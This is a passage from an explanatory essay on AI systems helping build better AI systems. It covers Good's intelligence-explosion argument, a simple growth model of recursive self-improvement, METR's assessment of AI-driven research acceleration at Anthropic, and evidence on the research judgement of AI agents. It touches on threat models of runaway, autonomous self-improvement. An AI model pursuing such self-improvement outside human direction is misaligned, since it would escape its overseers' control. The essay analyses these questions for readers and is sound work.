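Machines can already build on their own solutions on a small scale. DreamCoder, a program-writing system, solves simple tasks, turns recurring pieces of code into new functions, and uses these to solve harder tasks. But people supply the tasks and the test of success. Cao and Yang say that no current system could form the concept of number from looking at five apples, seven chairs and three people if it had never been exposed to mathematics.

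The verifier gap is the more serious objection to selection. The problems that would show a new concept's value may not exist yet, because nobody can state them without the concept. This differs from testing a new drug, which may take years but has a known criterion for success. An evaluator that tests ideas only on today's problems would discard such a concept. Cao and Yang suggest keeping a population of apparently useless ideas until some of them turn out to matter. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine does this to a limited extent by keeping agents with low scores, but the system still evaluates every agent on the same set of programming tasks.

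This limitation is real but probably less general than Cao and Yang suggest. Many important concepts helped with problems that people could already state. Negative numbers gave solutions to equations that people could already write down, and Rudolf Clausius developed the idea of entropy while studying how heat engines turn heat into work. An evaluator designed without either concept could still have rewarded the better solutions they made possible. Similarly, a proof-checking program will accept a proof that uses a new definition, provided each step follows.

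Natural selection is another counterexample of a sort, because it produced brains that could invent the concept of entropy even though it never favored anyone for doing so. Cao and Yang could reply that people then needed centuries of argument and experiment to decide which of their ideas to keep, and that no one has automated this process. A machine may not need such a process for problems with a clear test, but the systems described here still rely on people to choose which new problems are worth solving.

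## AI systems used to build better AI systems

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. If the better models then speed up the research further, the process is a loop of recursive self-improvement, the fifth meaning of "evolve". The self-rewriting agents in the last section improved only the code around a fixed language model, but AI companies use AI to help make the language model itself. People disagree about whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating, and about whether machines need it to surpass humans.

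### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

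It does follow from the definition that such a machine could design better machines than we can. But the argument makes three assumptions.

- Somebody has already built a machine that surpasses us. The explosion comes afterwards, so it can't explain how the machine got past us in the first place.
- Beating any one person at design is enough. In practice, large organisations design chips and AI models, and a machine that was better than any single engineer might still be worse than the whole company. Running many copies of it could close this gap.
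- Designers improve faster than the design problem gets harder. Chalmers's proportionality thesis states a similar assumption openly. If it fails, each generation may add less than the one before, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

### Starting the loop below human level

AI systems can help build better AI systems before Good's ultraintelligent machine exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this improvement loop can involve people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers together. The loop is recursive if the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity for further improvement. Using more AI in research is not enough to show that this is happening.

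*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar distinction between getting better at a task and getting better at improving. AlphaZero became much better at chess without becoming any better at designing chess programs, but a language model that helps engineers find faster training methods can contribute to a successor that helps them more.

An AI model can be useful in AI research even if it is worse than people at the hardest parts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that inventions as important as the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental work, which Claude now handles well. Even if Claude never gets good at choosing research directions, it could help each engineer get far more done.

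But the remaining human work would limit the gain, as waiting for experiments does. If people still had to do 5% of the work at their old speed, the whole project could go at most 20 times faster. The loop can therefore start with fairly limited assistants, but it can keep accelerating only if AI takes over more and more of what people do.

### A simple model of the loop

Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on a given amount of hardware. Let $R$ be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. A simple assumption is that

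$$A = R^{\,r}$$

where $r$ measures how well research pays off. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the hardware stays fixed.

To double $A$, total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so it also does research twice as fast. Each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

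times as long as the last. If $r$ is 1.3, each doubling takes 1.70 times as much research but only 0.85 times as long. If $r$ is 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. The following table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 3 months | 2.7 years |
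| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 27 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times better. With $r$ at 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years and five months. That is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before then, for example because the software approaches the best its hardware allows. With $r$ at 0.7, progress continues indefinitely without an explosion.

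### What chips and experiments change

In the model, research requires only thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training AI systems, which takes chips. Suppose that with a fixed number of chips, 1% more AI labour produces only $\alpha$% more research. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-\alpha}$ times as long as the last. With $r$ at 1.3 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, this factor is about 1.2, so progress slows even though $r$ is above 1. Progress speeds up only if $r \times \alpha$ is above 1.

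Economists call numbers like $r$ and $\alpha$ elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses models with several loops to show that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

In another loop, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, so hardware doesn't stay fixed. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. However, a new chip factory takes years to build, so this loop is slower than one that runs through software alone.

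Experiments also take time. If every doubling needs a training run of at least two months, no doubling can be faster than that. With $r$ at 1.3 and a first doubling of six months, progress would reach this limit at the eighth doubling and then continue at one doubling every two months. Adding AI researchers doesn't remove the limit if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Phil Trammell examined this kind of constraint in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). According to the report's title, limits on doing work in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

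### Estimates of the loop's strength

Nobody knows $r$ precisely. Epoch AI researchers estimated it from the history of particular kinds of software, and got values below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition. Research staff and computing power grew together in the past, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to progress.

In a 2025 forecast, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a median of 1.2 for $r$, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. These estimates are mostly informed guesses, and the range for $r$ allows for both an explosion and a slowdown.

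The forecast concerns what would happen after AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues looked at the loop as it was in 2026. A rough calculation suggested that it was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, although it seemed to be getting stronger. They also warned that AI might improve more at the tests used in AI research than at other valuable work.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to start improving itself without people at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

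The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for instance, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a strong objection to assuming that progress must accelerate, but the simple model allows for this rising difficulty. Even with $r$ at 1.3, each doubling takes 70% more research than the last. The doubling still arrives sooner because the researchers have improved by more than 70%.

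Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. When one part of a process speeds up, another part becomes the slowest, as chips do when $\alpha$ is low. He also argues that enormous growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance, such as a fairly constant rise in the ratings of chess programs. These gains look slower in rating points than in odds, because every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten. But Thorstad is right that software 1,000 times more efficient needn't be anything like 1,000 times more intelligent.

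His last main point is that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and needs very good evidence. This argument is persuasive against an explosion that continues until machines far surpass us. An acceleration of only a few doublings is a much less extraordinary claim, and it could still matter a great deal if machines were already close to human level.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

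The best outside evidence about AI systems being used to build better ones comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

The team compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025 using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included models that Anthropic had not released. After October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made roughly two years of historical progress in one.

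To find the cause, the team looked at data on training methods, computing power, staff numbers and code, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If both central estimates are correct, Anthropic's progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace instead of 1.9 times.

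Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, before METR added newer unreleased models. METR's overall judgement was that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

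The result for all companies together matters because Epoch AI's public index shows the best scores rising at a steady rate since September 2024. The unreleased models may explain the difference, since they don't appear in a public index. Another possible explanation, which METR mentions, is that Anthropic had an unusually slow start, making its later progress look more like an acceleration. The index may also exaggerate real progress because it relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own finding that progress sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

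Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

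Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks".

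METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation holds only if no bottleneck appears, which is the part METR was least sure about.

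On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in that risk report, from August, that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought that the report's public version understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

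### Faster workers and faster progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't translate directly into progress for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

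Staff may partly be mistaking speed at one task for speed at the whole job. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time, doing it 12 times faster makes the whole job less than twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter standard, under which a gain is fourfold only if the company would be just as happy to give up AI and have all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research doubted that an earlier model had produced a gain that large.

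Anthropic also reports, in *When AI builds itself*, that its engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI wrote much of it. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the figure still implies that each researcher's productivity more than doubled. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

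Another measure is the share of research that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research led by Claude at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none entirely without people.

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The figures below are from its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*.

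| Time the task would take a person | Finished alone, March 2026 | Finished alone, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varies a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

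OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are only opinions, but the question made researchers compare the agents with something they value, so the answers are probably more informative than a quick poll about productivity.

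Naam argues that these internal records should make people more sceptical of benchmarks. METR's tests suggested that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Over the first seven months of the year, models at OpenAI reached 80% only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. In a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show a widening gap between real work and forecasts.

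The comparison isn't exact, as Naam acknowledges, because the tasks differ. A researcher might also step in when the agent hasn't failed, because she has changed her mind about what she wants. Still, it is reasonable to expect agents to do worse on real projects than on tests, because real projects have vague goals and large, untidy code. OpenAI's success rates can also rise quickly and still fall further behind a forecast that rises faster.

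### Research judgement

METR's next capability update, from 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the new tests that models designed for AI systems useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

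The failure at designing tests matters especially when AI systems are used to build better ones, because someone has to decide whether each new model is really better. People also had to supply the evaluator in evolutionary search. A company that couldn't trust its tests might use AI to make faster and faster progress towards the wrong goal.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before the papers were public. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers behind the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

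Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach, but they were unusually well placed to notice a weak argument or an experiment that didn't answer the question. The study suggests that the agents had more trouble deciding what would count as a good answer than writing and running the code.

Another METR experiment tested the loop directly by asking agents to speed up the training of a small language model. They worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that a further 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labor. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster.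 The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer thought many of the agents' ideas were unoriginal but called one from GPT-5.5 clever.

The agents started from the contest's 78th record, which volunteers had already heavily optimised, so easy gains were scarce. Newer models may also do better. But the result shows that an AI system can help improve AI training and still cost more than paying a person to do it, at least beyond the first few cheap improvements.

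Anthropic and OpenAI describe much the same weakness in their systems. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing goals. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

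Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning needs quick rewards, and a research direction may take a year to prove worthwhile. Models may still acquire some good judgement from other training, as they acquired many abilities that nobody trained directly. An assistant also doesn't need perfect judgement to propose ten directions for a person to choose from.

### Which "self" improves

At Anthropic and OpenAI, people use one model to help produce another, with different weights and perhaps a different architecture. The older model stays as it was, so the term "self-improvement" is inaccurate in suggesting that one machine makes itself better. Over several rounds, the company as a whole improves, including its staff, models, data, software and computers. All three routes that Genewein and colleagues distinguish (genetic, memetic and cooperative) can contribute to this.

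Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. OpenAI uses the term for AI accelerating the development of future AI, which has probably begun. The Indian Express reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, and no company has shown such a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids the confusion by calling the second kind "autonomous recursive self-improvement" and examining where people are still involved in the process.

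METR's central estimates suggest that if Anthropic stopped using AI, its progress would slow by more than a third but continue. The evidence on research judgement suggests that progress would soon stall if the people left. For now, it makes more sense to say that AI companies are improving themselves with the help of AI than that AI is improving itself.

### Whether machines need the loop to surpass us

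AlphaZero surpassed people at chess without helping to design its successor, so narrow superhuman ability doesn't require AI systems that build better ones. The growth model doesn't require them for superintelligence either. In the model, software would still improve if people did all the research, and there is no barrier at the human level.

But the difference in time could be enormous. Suppose again that $r$ is 1.3 and the first doubling takes six months. If AI does all the research and gets faster as it improves, the first ten doublings take less than three years. If a fixed number of people do the research at a constant speed, each doubling takes 1.70 times as long as the last, and all ten take about 146 years. Real companies hire more people and buy more chips, which would shorten the 146 years a lot. Even so, progress that people could make in principle might not happen in anyone's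 lifetime without help from AI.

Using AI to build better AI would speed up progress even if the process never became self-sustaining. If researchers would otherwise need twenty years to build a superintelligent system, working twice as fast throughout would get them there in ten. An intelligence explosion would matter more for how far machines advance after that. Machines might then find designs that no group of people could have found, but a machine that could do this without human help would already have surpassed people at designing machines.
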